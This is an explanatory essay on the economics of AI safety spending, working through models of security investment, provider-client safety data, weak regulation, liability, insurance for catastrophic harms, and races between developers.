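Here y is the number of dollars that the first dollar of spending saves. The derivative of the right-hand side is (1 − ln y)/y², which is positive when y is below e (about 2.72) and negative when y is above it. The share therefore peaks at y = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%. On this curve, a firm that expects to lose $10 million a year to breaches should never spend more than $3.7 million a year on preventing them. At that peak, 37% of the original risk remains, so the firm's spending and expected losses still total $7.4 million a year.

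The best share is usually lower. In the opening example, y is 50 and the share is 7.8%, because a small budget removes nearly all the risk. For the other family, power laws, the limit is 25% if risk falls in inverse proportion to one plus spending, and between 25% and 37% if the power law is steeper.

In Gordon and Loeb's exponential family, spending becomes less effective as vulnerability approaches 100%. Very exposed information can leak in so many ways that blocking a few hardly helps. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%.

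Gordon and Loeb also cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach within a year, and infer from this that many firms spend too little on security. But in their own model, a firm that spends exactly the right amount will still suffer some breaches, which is a reason to doubt the inference.

### Curves that break the rule

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every smooth curve with diminishing returns. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to a large class of curves. The limit holds if the percentage of the remaining risk that each additional dollar removes never rises. This includes exponential curves, where that percentage is constant, and power laws, where it falls.

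Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves on which the percentage rises. In his family, a budget of b eliminates the risk completely:

d(x) = d0·(1 − x/b)^k

Optimal spending can be as much as ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss. This share approaches 50% as k falls to 2, and Willemson showed that a slightly altered curve can come equally close to 50% while meeting all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. If one technical smoothness condition is dropped, k can fall toward 1 and the share approaches 100%. At that extreme, every dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left, so a firm that expects to lose $10 million and can eliminate the risk for $9 million should spend the $9 million.

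Attackers who respond to defenses can also push spending above the limit. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and that the best budget can jump from that amount to zero as the system's initial vulnerability changes. This matters for AI developers because people who try to steal a model or get around its safeguards adapt to the developer's defenses, unlike a chatbot's accidental errors.

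On the exponential curve, counting outsiders' losses can raise the best level of spending by more than 37% of those losses' expected value. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports a finding that the increase is at most 37%, but on this curve that is true only of the upper limit on spending. Suppose a firm expects to lose $1 million and its first dollar of protection saves exactly a dollar, so it spends nothing. If outsiders expect to lose another $1.72 million, the best spending for the firm and outsiders together is $1 million, or 58% of the outsiders' loss.

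### One provider and many clients

AI developers sell much of their product to other companies, which use it to serve the public. Tsoy models one language model provider and several competing client firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a traveler bad advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a model that does its clients less harm.

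The provider first buys safety data and trains the model on it. Each client then bargains with the provider over an access fee. Next, each client can buy its own safety data and train its copy further. Finally, the clients decide how much to sell.

Accidents cost a client b/N^β for each unit it sells, where N is the effective amount of safety data:

N = k + n^ρ

The amount of the client's own data is k, and the amount of the provider's is n. The exponent β comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps every client but fits each client's business less well than the client's own data.

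A client buys data until the last batch saves as much as it costs. If A is the client's loss of profit when its cost per unit rises by one, and λ is the price of a batch, this happens at

N = (β·A·b/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1, A·b is $4 million and a batch costs $10,000. The client then wants 20 batches, which reduce its accident costs to $200,000. If the provider's data is worth 8 batches to this client, the client buys the other 12. If the provider supplies more, the client buys less, and the total stays at 20 unless the provider's data alone is worth more than 20 batches.

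### Why clients buy so much safety

A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking business from its rivals. Each client ignores its rivals' losses when deciding how much safety data to buy. Clients therefore buy more than would maximize the combined profits of the clients and the provider.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to 32 clients that each choose 20 batches. Similarity measures how easily consumers can replace one client's product with another's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

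| Similarity of products | Clients' choice | Best for joint profits | Best for profits and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 12.3 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.9 | 18.1 |

When the products are fairly similar, clients buy more than three times as much safety data as would be best for the industry. That excess is mostly good for consumers, who get lower prices. The last column also leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Including it usually raises the best level of safety, but Tsoy points out that safety data also lowers costs and so increases sales, which can increase the total harm if most accidents are ones that data can't prevent.

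More competition among clients doesn't always bring more safety. Each additional rival reduces the other clients' sales, so each of them gains less from lowering its accident costs.

### Why the provider may buy too little

The provider's data saves money for every client, but the provider receives only part of the saving. By the time it bargains over fees, it has already paid for the data, and each client keeps a share of the benefit. With a flat subscription fee, and as long as clients still buy some data themselves, the provider chooses

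n = (m·φ·ρ·λ/λp)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of clients, φ is the provider's share of the gains from each deal and λp is the price it pays for a batch. The amount that maximizes joint profits, given the clients' behavior, comes from the same formula with φ set to 1.

With 32 clients again, φ and ρ both at one half, and the same data price for everyone, the provider buys 64 batches, which are worth 8 to each client. Joint profits would be highest if it bought 256, worth 16 to each client. The industry buys 448 batches in total (64 by the provider and 12 by each client), but 384 would give the same protection.

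In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes $640,000 but doesn't make anyone less safe, because the clients make up the difference. Safety does fall when a provider has so many clients that its data has completely replaced theirs, because then no client will make up a small shortfall. The clients would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidize the provider's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

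The form of the fee also matters. A charge per token (the unit of text that a model processes) makes each sale more expensive, so the client loses some business as well as the fee. With 32 clients and a similarity of 0.5, each dollar of these fees reduces a client's profit by about $1.30. The provider can therefore collect less and buys 38 batches instead of 64.

### Minimum standards

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety. A rule requiring clients to have at least 15 batches' worth of protection would change nothing in the example, because they already have 20. A rule requiring 30 would make each client spend another $100,000 to avoid $67,000 of accidents. A much stricter rule could lead clients to stop using the AI model.

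A standard imposed on the provider can lower its profit even if it raises the industry's total profit. Suppose a regulator requires the 256 batches that would maximize joint profits. The provider pays $1.92 million more for data and recovers $1.28 million through higher fees, so it loses $640,000 while its clients gain $1.28 million. If the standard were strict enough, the provider would leave the market.

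In the model, moving part of the clients' existing liability to the provider doesn't affect safety, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending. But if the provider has to pay mostly for accidents that nobody can prevent, the added cost makes the whole business less profitable and can reduce safety spending.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

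*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes how the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it invest in safety. In the simplest version of the analysis, the two first agree on how to divide the revenue. The creator then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

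Suppose the creator and the specialist split the revenue equally, and a safety level of 1 brings in revenue of 1. Each adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the creator can stop investing, because the specialist will provide all of the required safety rather than give up the product. The specialist's profit falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, while the creator's rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the legal minimum, so the lowest requirements in that range reduce it the most.

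Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect however the two parties split the revenue, unless one takes all of it. Rules for both parties work much better. If the creator has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product a level of 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked to agree on these levels without a regulator, but the specialist moves last and would have gained by breaking the agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

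Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The difference in bargaining is enough to explain it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the creator receives a fixed share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, the provider receives a share of what clients gain after paying for their own safety work, so shifting that work onto them reduces the provider's fees.

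Combining Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs with Tsoy's bargaining removes the backfiring effect. A requirement below the current level of safety can't make any of the creator's options more profitable, and it leaves the creator's current choice just as profitable, so the creator has no reason to change.

Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the customer. A large company that negotiates its own contract can demand a lower fee if it has to do more safety work, but a small one that pays the listed price can't. Weak rules are therefore most likely to backfire when they are aimed at small application developers.

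### Do buyers pay for safety?

Both economic models assume that safety earns money, without testing this against data. In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue rises directly with safety. In Tsoy's, clients know what accidents cost them and how quickly more data would prevent them. Real buyers may find it hard to tell which of two AI models is safer before they sign a contract, in which case the safer provider can't easily charge more.

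Tsoy also assumes that safety data never makes a model less useful. But in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the automated researchers' fixes lowered instruction-following scores. Customers would probably notice that loss sooner than a drop in rare accidents.

Economists could use sales records to estimate how much buyers pay for safety. They could compare the prices of equally capable models with different safety records, or check whether a provider loses clients to rivals after a well-publicized accident. Gordon and Loeb, who modeled how much firms should spend on computer security, called for similar research into whether firms spend that amount.

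Even strong evidence of demand for safety would apply only to ordinary accidents. The models by Tsoy and by Gordon and Loeb leave out catastrophic losses. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a chatbot that can't help a stranger make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be its customers.

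## Catastrophes larger than the developer's assets

People who aren't an AI developer's customers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue if it harms them. If courts always made the developer pay for the whole harm, its private loss would equal society's. In a catastrophe, however, the harm may exceed everything the developer owns. Lawyers call a party in this position judgment-proof.

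### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. They would lose $30,000 whether the harm was $30,000 or $100,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

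As before, the socially optimal level of care minimizes spending on care plus expected harm, x + p(x)·h. A company that cares only about its expected costs, and whose assets y are smaller than h, minimizes x + p(x)·y, so each dollar it spends on care saves it less than it saves society. Shavell shows that under strict liability, where injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, such a company takes no care if its assets are below a certain level. Above that level, it takes more care the more assets it has.

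The developer in the opening worked example faces a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would cost society $10 trillion. If it can lose at most $1 trillion, it will choose the budgets in the second column.

| Return curve | Developer's spending | Risk left | Best spending for society | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $3.2 billion | 0.2% | $7.8 billion | 0.02% |
| Power law | $2.2 billion | 0.32% | $9 billion | 0.1% |
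| Logarithmic | $0.7 billion | 0.52% | $7.2 billion | 0.36% |

On the exponential curve, the developer spends about 40% of what society would want, which leaves ten times the risk that the full amount would leave. On the logarithmic curve, it spends only a tenth of what society would want but leaves 1.5 times the risk. An outsider therefore needs to know the return curve, as well as the budgets, to tell how much danger a shortfall creates. In all three cases, underspending saves the developer $5 billion to $7 billion and adds $17 billion to $22 billion to society's expected loss.

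The developer will also build models that it shouldn't. On the exponential curve, its safety spending and its own expected loss total $5.2 billion, so it will build any model that earns more than that, even though the total cost to society is $23.2 billion.

Many developers have less than $1 trillion to lose. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Valuations have since risen quickly, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But victims could probably collect much less than a company's market value. Trout points out that AI startups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and the skills of employees, who are free to leave.

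A developer with less than $200 billion to lose would spend nothing on safety under the exponential curve, because the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

### Harm that is hard to trace or slow to appear

A developer may avoid paying for harm even when it has the money. If AI agents from several companies interact and cause a disaster, victims may not be able to show whose agent was responsible. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms of this kind unless the law changes. Other harms may appear only years after a model's release.

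The effects of these problems multiply together. Suppose the developer with $1 trillion to lose has a 50% chance of being held responsible by a court, and the harm appears after ten years. If the developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, it treats the possible $1 trillion loss as equivalent to a loss of $193 billion today. That is just below the $200 billion threshold, so its safety budget falls from $3.2 billion to zero. Society should discount later harm too, but at 2% a year its best budget would fall only from $7.8 billion to $7.4 billion.

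Government help weakens the incentive further. After a disaster, a government may pay for the emergency response and support the victims, or rescue a company it considers vital to the economy or national security. Trout expects this to become more likely as governments come to see AI as vital.

### Safety knowledge that rivals can use

Even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would spend too little on some kinds of research, because its rivals can use the results for free. Suppose that five developers each face their own risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and that a $1 billion research project would lower each risk by 0.005 percentage points. The project would save society $2.5 billion in expected harm. A developer that was fully liable for its own catastrophe would save only $0.5 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the project. If the developer had only $1 trillion to lose, it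 would save just $50 million.

Trout expects the problem to be worst for exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and produces ideas that others can copy. Developers have more reason to refine methods they already use in their products. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included common problems such as biased decisions, which may mean they considered catastrophic risks the most neglected.

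Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put a similar problem into an equation. They model companies that deploy AI agents and decide how much effort, v, to put into verifying the agents' work. One company's effort also helps the others by producing tools, precedents and shared knowledge about safety. Each company chooses the level of effort at which

κ′(v) = ϑ·(1 − τ)·L·∂s/∂V

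The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, L is the amount of work the agents do, τ is the proportion of it that matches what people intended, s is the proportion that people can afford to verify, and V is all companies' combined effort. Without ϑ, the right side is the harm that a little more effort would prevent. ϑ is the fraction of the social cost that the company counts. A planner acting for society would set ϑ to 1. It falls toward zero when harms are diffuse or delayed, or when courts rarely enforce the law.

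If the cost of verification rises with the square of effort and each unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm, a company that counts a tenth of the social cost makes a tenth of the effort that would be best for society. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate ϑ, the share of the social cost that a company counts, and their equation covers companies that use agents, not the safety budgets of companies that train them. Their model also has infinitely many companies, each too small to change V noticeably, so most of the benefit of a company's effort goes to others. Making each company pay for its own accidents would therefore not raise ϑ to 1.

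### Founders who fear catastrophe

The calculations so far assume that a developer cares only about money. Trout considers this far too simple for an industry whose leaders talk about extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Developers' founders and staff would be among the victims of such a catastrophe.

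Employees' fear for their own lives changes the example very little. If the developer has 5,000 employees and values each life at $10 million, their deaths add $50 billion to the $1 trillion it already stands to lose. The developer's best safety budget rises by about $0.1 billion, and the remaining risk falls from 0.2% to 0.19%. Also counting three relatives for each employee lowers the risk to 0.17%.

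Concern for strangers has a much larger effect. If the developer gives other people's losses a tenth of the weight of its own, it spends $4.5 billion and the risk falls to about 0.1%. If it gives them a third, it spends $6 billion and the risk falls to 0.05%. A moderately altruistic developer could remove most of the excess risk, as long as its investors allowed it to and its rivals did not force it to spend less on safety.

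A developer that counts everyone's losses in full will still spend too little on safety if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it believes the initial risk is 0.1% when it is really 1%. It will then spend $3.2 billion and leave a risk of 0.2%, the same as the selfish developer that estimates the risk correctly. Trout argues that such mistakes are likely, because technology founders tend to be overconfident and venture capital rewards them for taking large risks.

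The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten well-meaning developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will release such a model. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers take more of the harm into account. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, identifies two gaps in US law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages (payments on top of compensation).

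Weil would close the first gap by applying strict liability to AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, where people must by law pay for injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

Shavell's model gives a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely, which is a stronger incentive than having fewer accidents. In the example, a developer with $3.7 trillion to lose would spend $5.8 billion under strict liability but the full $7.8 billion under a perfectly enforced negligence rule. A developer with $1 trillion to lose would spend $3.2 billion under either rule, because it would rather risk losing everything than spend $7.8 billion.

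A court enforcing the negligence rule would have to know that $7.8 billion was the right amount. According to Trout, courts in practice compare a company's behavior with the best practices of its industry. If every developer spends too little, none will look negligent. Strict liability avoids this problem, but it can't make a developer pay more than it has.

Punitive damages address that limit. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding them to the compensation for smaller accidents, so that a developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has money. In the example, the harm exceeds what the developer can lose by $9 trillion, so at a 1% risk the developer ignores $90 billion of expected loss. Suppose the same weaknesses also have a 30% chance of causing a smaller accident. Punitive damages of $300 billion for that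 accident would make the developer count the missing $90 billion. If safety work reduces both probabilities in the same proportion, the developer will spend roughly the $7.8 billion that is best for society.

This works only if the smaller accidents are fairly common. If their probability were 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay. For a developer with $1 trillion in assets, the smaller accidents must be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. The system would not cover a catastrophe that comes without warning.

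A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection and would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The amount would depend on how closely the two are related, which a court would have to estimate without any record of AI catastrophes. He also says his recommendations are much more controversial than his account of existing law, mainly among people who doubt the risk or think the proposals are politically impossible.

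Others give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the central policy problem. Shavell lists direct regulation as a possible remedy and points out that it works even when companies can't pay damages. The value of regulation depends on whether regulators know which precautions to require, and companies that follow the rules still don't pay for the harm that remains.

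### Compulsory insurance

An insurer could pay for harm that the developer can't, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. For the developer in the example, full insurance at a fair price would raise total expected cost from $5.2 billion to $9.8 billion, so a government would have to make insurance compulsory.

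The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can, it will charge less for safer models, and the developer will spend the full $7.8 billion to keep its premium down. If it can't, safety spending won't lower the premium and the insurer will pay for any catastrophe, so the developer will spend nothing. The risk will then be 1%, five times what it would be without insurance.

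Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds the same trade-off. Requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets instead can exclude some that ought to operate. Shavell (1986) describes a chemical plant that might do millions of dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A company that could afford the expected losses shouldn't have to own millions. A requirement to hold $10 trillion would exclude every AI developer.

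No insurer could cover $10 trillion either. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. Adding that to the $1 trillion the developer can already lose would raise its best safety budget by only about $40 million.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, isn't the main problem for the largest developers, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion. Trout chose that figure because it is about the most that insurers could cover. AI could do more damage than that, and none of these companies could pay for a loss of $10 trillion.

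The better argument for insurance is that insurers can inspect developers, enforce minimum precautions and pay for research that all developers need. Trout's evidence from other industries is mixed. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the inspections. It already insured plant operators against claims from the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

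After that accident, US operators realized that one company's mistake could ruin the whole industry. They set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and an institute to inspect one another's plants. Operators have to join the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect their premiums. The institute once got two executives at a plant owner dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout regards the arrangement as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, though it also relies on the regulator's power to revoke licenses.

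Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution. Insurers can also reduce their losses by helping clients avoid liability, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches.

Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from a few major developers. The rules would encourage a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit of any research it paid for. Trout expects much less from requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover with many exclusions.

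Even a well-designed requirement would leave the insurer with too little at stake. If the insurer covered five developers for $20 billion each, the $1 billion research project described earlier would save it only $5 million. It would pay for such research only if the research also prevented many smaller claims. Trout's proposal, like Weil's, therefore works best if small and large disasters have the same causes.

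Insurance against such catastrophes is also difficult to price. Trout finds that insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about, including nuclear accidents, but that they didn't anticipate the September 11 attacks or the long Covid-19 lockdowns. Insurers might refuse to cover catastrophic AI risks, or charge more than 10% of the amount insured, which would be over $2 billion for a $20 billion policy. If the high price reflected the insurer's uncertainty more than the developer's conduct, safety spending would do little to lower it.

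Trout suggests that a government could act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers for risks that no private insurer will accept. In the example, the charge for the $9 trillion that the developer can't pay would be $90 billion at a risk of 1% and $1.8 billion at 0.02%. This would give the developer the right incentive before any accident happened, but only if the government could tell those two risks apart.

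### Laws and proposals in 2026

Existing insurance leaves most of the catastrophic risk uncovered. Trout reports that ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that insurers had begun to add exclusions for AI.

Some states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risks, mainly to make developers disclose and manage them. Trout cites California's SB 53, a transparency law, and New York's RAISE Act, which Mondaq reports will take effect on January 1, 2027. Another California bill, SB 813, proposed private regulatory organizations for AI. Trout doubts that such intervention is needed for ordinary product accidents, because companies have started to sell insurance for them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were turning some practices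 into legal requirements.

Compulsory insurance for frontier developers was still a proposal when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by Weil. By then, his plan combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The US nuclear industry has had a similar system since 1975, when the Price-Anderson Act began requiring plant operators to share losses that exceed their first layer of insurance. Operators pay only after an accident, and Trout notes that the arrangement did not lead them to create an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island.

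## Safety spending in a race between developers

Liability and insurance change how much a developer loses in a catastrophe, but its safety spending also depends on its rivals, who may take its customers while it runs more tests. Economists and philosophers have modeled this as a race and disagree about whether competitors who care only about profit would ever slow down together.

### Trading safety for speed

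*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

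Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. The added risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005, because it would have won only half the time. Both teams therefore cut their safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from another small cut would be equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

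In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = μ/(e·n), or full safety if that number is above 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. A follower can overtake a leader with safety level s only if its own is below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)·s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of up to Δ/e. If the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

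The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the risk in this model. The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to cut corners on safety. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. When μ, the relative importance of capability, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

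In this model, the risk falls when safety slows teams down less. New methods that halved the speed a team gives up for safety would have the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 67% to 42% if every team knew all capabilities, and from 50% to zero if no team did.

Sharing the prize also reduces the risk. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add an agreement that the winner will donate a share of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner donates half, every team values donated money half as much as its own profit, and everyone knows all capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the agreement has the same effect as cutting enmity to 0.67. The risk falls from 67% to 52%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.24. The agreement takes effect only if every team signs, and the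 teams must trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Cheaper compute and cheaper safety

In the Armstrong model, the only downside of safety for a team is finishing later. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers also pay for the compute that they split between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1 equals its share of the developers' total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d.

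A developer that multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c changes its odds of avoiding a disaster by a factor of

c^(α − θ·β)

The exponents are those of the safety production function described earlier. If α equals θ·β, the extra performance cancels the benefit of the extra safety compute. This is also the condition for a constant safety tax. With α and β at 0.5, it holds when θ is 1. When θ is 2, doubling both safety and performance compute cuts the odds of a safe outcome by 29%.

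The same condition determines whether cheaper compute makes a race more dangerous. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a lower price reduces safety if θ is above α/β and increases it if θ is below. They checked this and their other claims by computer for many combinations of values because the equations were too complicated for general proofs.

Their equations can also describe a discount on safety compute alone, though they don't analyze one. The table gives the equilibrium risk for two identical developers, either of which can cause a disaster. In it, α, β and d are 0.5, and each developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the total risk starts at 19%.

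| θ | Risk at the original price | All compute at half price | Only safety compute at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 20.0% | 17.8% |

When θ is 1, halving the price of all compute leads both developers to double their safety and performance compute, and the risk stays at 19%. Halving the price of safety compute alone reduces the risk. It would fall to 14% if the developers doubled their safety compute and left their performance compute unchanged. Instead they buy 73% more safety compute and 15% more performance compute, because winning is worth more when disaster is less likely. This response cancels about two-fifths of the possible reduction in risk.

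Developers would respond the same way to better safety methods. A discovery that made a given amount of safety compute produce 41% better odds would have the same effect on risk as the half-price offer. Developers would cancel out the entire safety gain if they aimed for a fixed level of risk and used every improvement in safety to go faster. A developer that releases any system with an estimated risk below 1% comes close to doing this.

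A subsidy for safety compute would also be hard to enforce, since the same chips can run safety or capability research and a developer could label capability research as safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work examine offering developers cheaper compute if they commit to a certain level of safety.

In the model, a large enough discount for only one developer can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A small discount may increase the risk. The result also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake would keep improving it even without competition.

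When developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, giving a discount to the one with less to lose is often better for safety than giving it to the more cautious one. The developer with less to lose is more likely to skimp on safety under competitive pressure, so relieving the pressure on it can do more good.

### When developers can slow down together

In both models, developers choose once and never see how their rivals respond, whereas real developers can watch each other and adjust. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. Later that month,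 in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government requiring it.

At every moment, each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

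A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. (These letters have different meanings in the Jensen model.) Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a company always develops at full speed, with a pacing strategy. In the latter, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Once they are level and at the threshold, both advance at the same speed as safety.

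Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a company's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and both companies discount future profit at 10% a year. After two years, a company that slows to the speed of safety is one year's progress behind where it would have been. If the hazard above the threshold is 5% a year, slowing down for those two years avoids about 10 percentage points of risk.

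If only one company slows down, giving up that year's progress costs it 20% of its profit, which is more than the avoided risk is worth. If both slow down, each regains 15% because its rival also slows, so the net loss is only 5% and slowing down is worthwhile.

The same comparison gives the two cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)·(α − β), which is 2.5% a year in the example. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − g)·α, which is 10% a year. The table shows each company's value in years of its current profit when both companies start at the threshold.

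| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Strategies in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing |
| 5% | 10 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% | 5 | 13.3 | Pacing |

At 1%, the danger is too small to justify the lost growth, so each company would break any agreement to slow down. At 15%, a leading company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Anthropic therefore wasn't necessarily sacrificing profit for safety when it decided in 2026 to delay training a powerful model.

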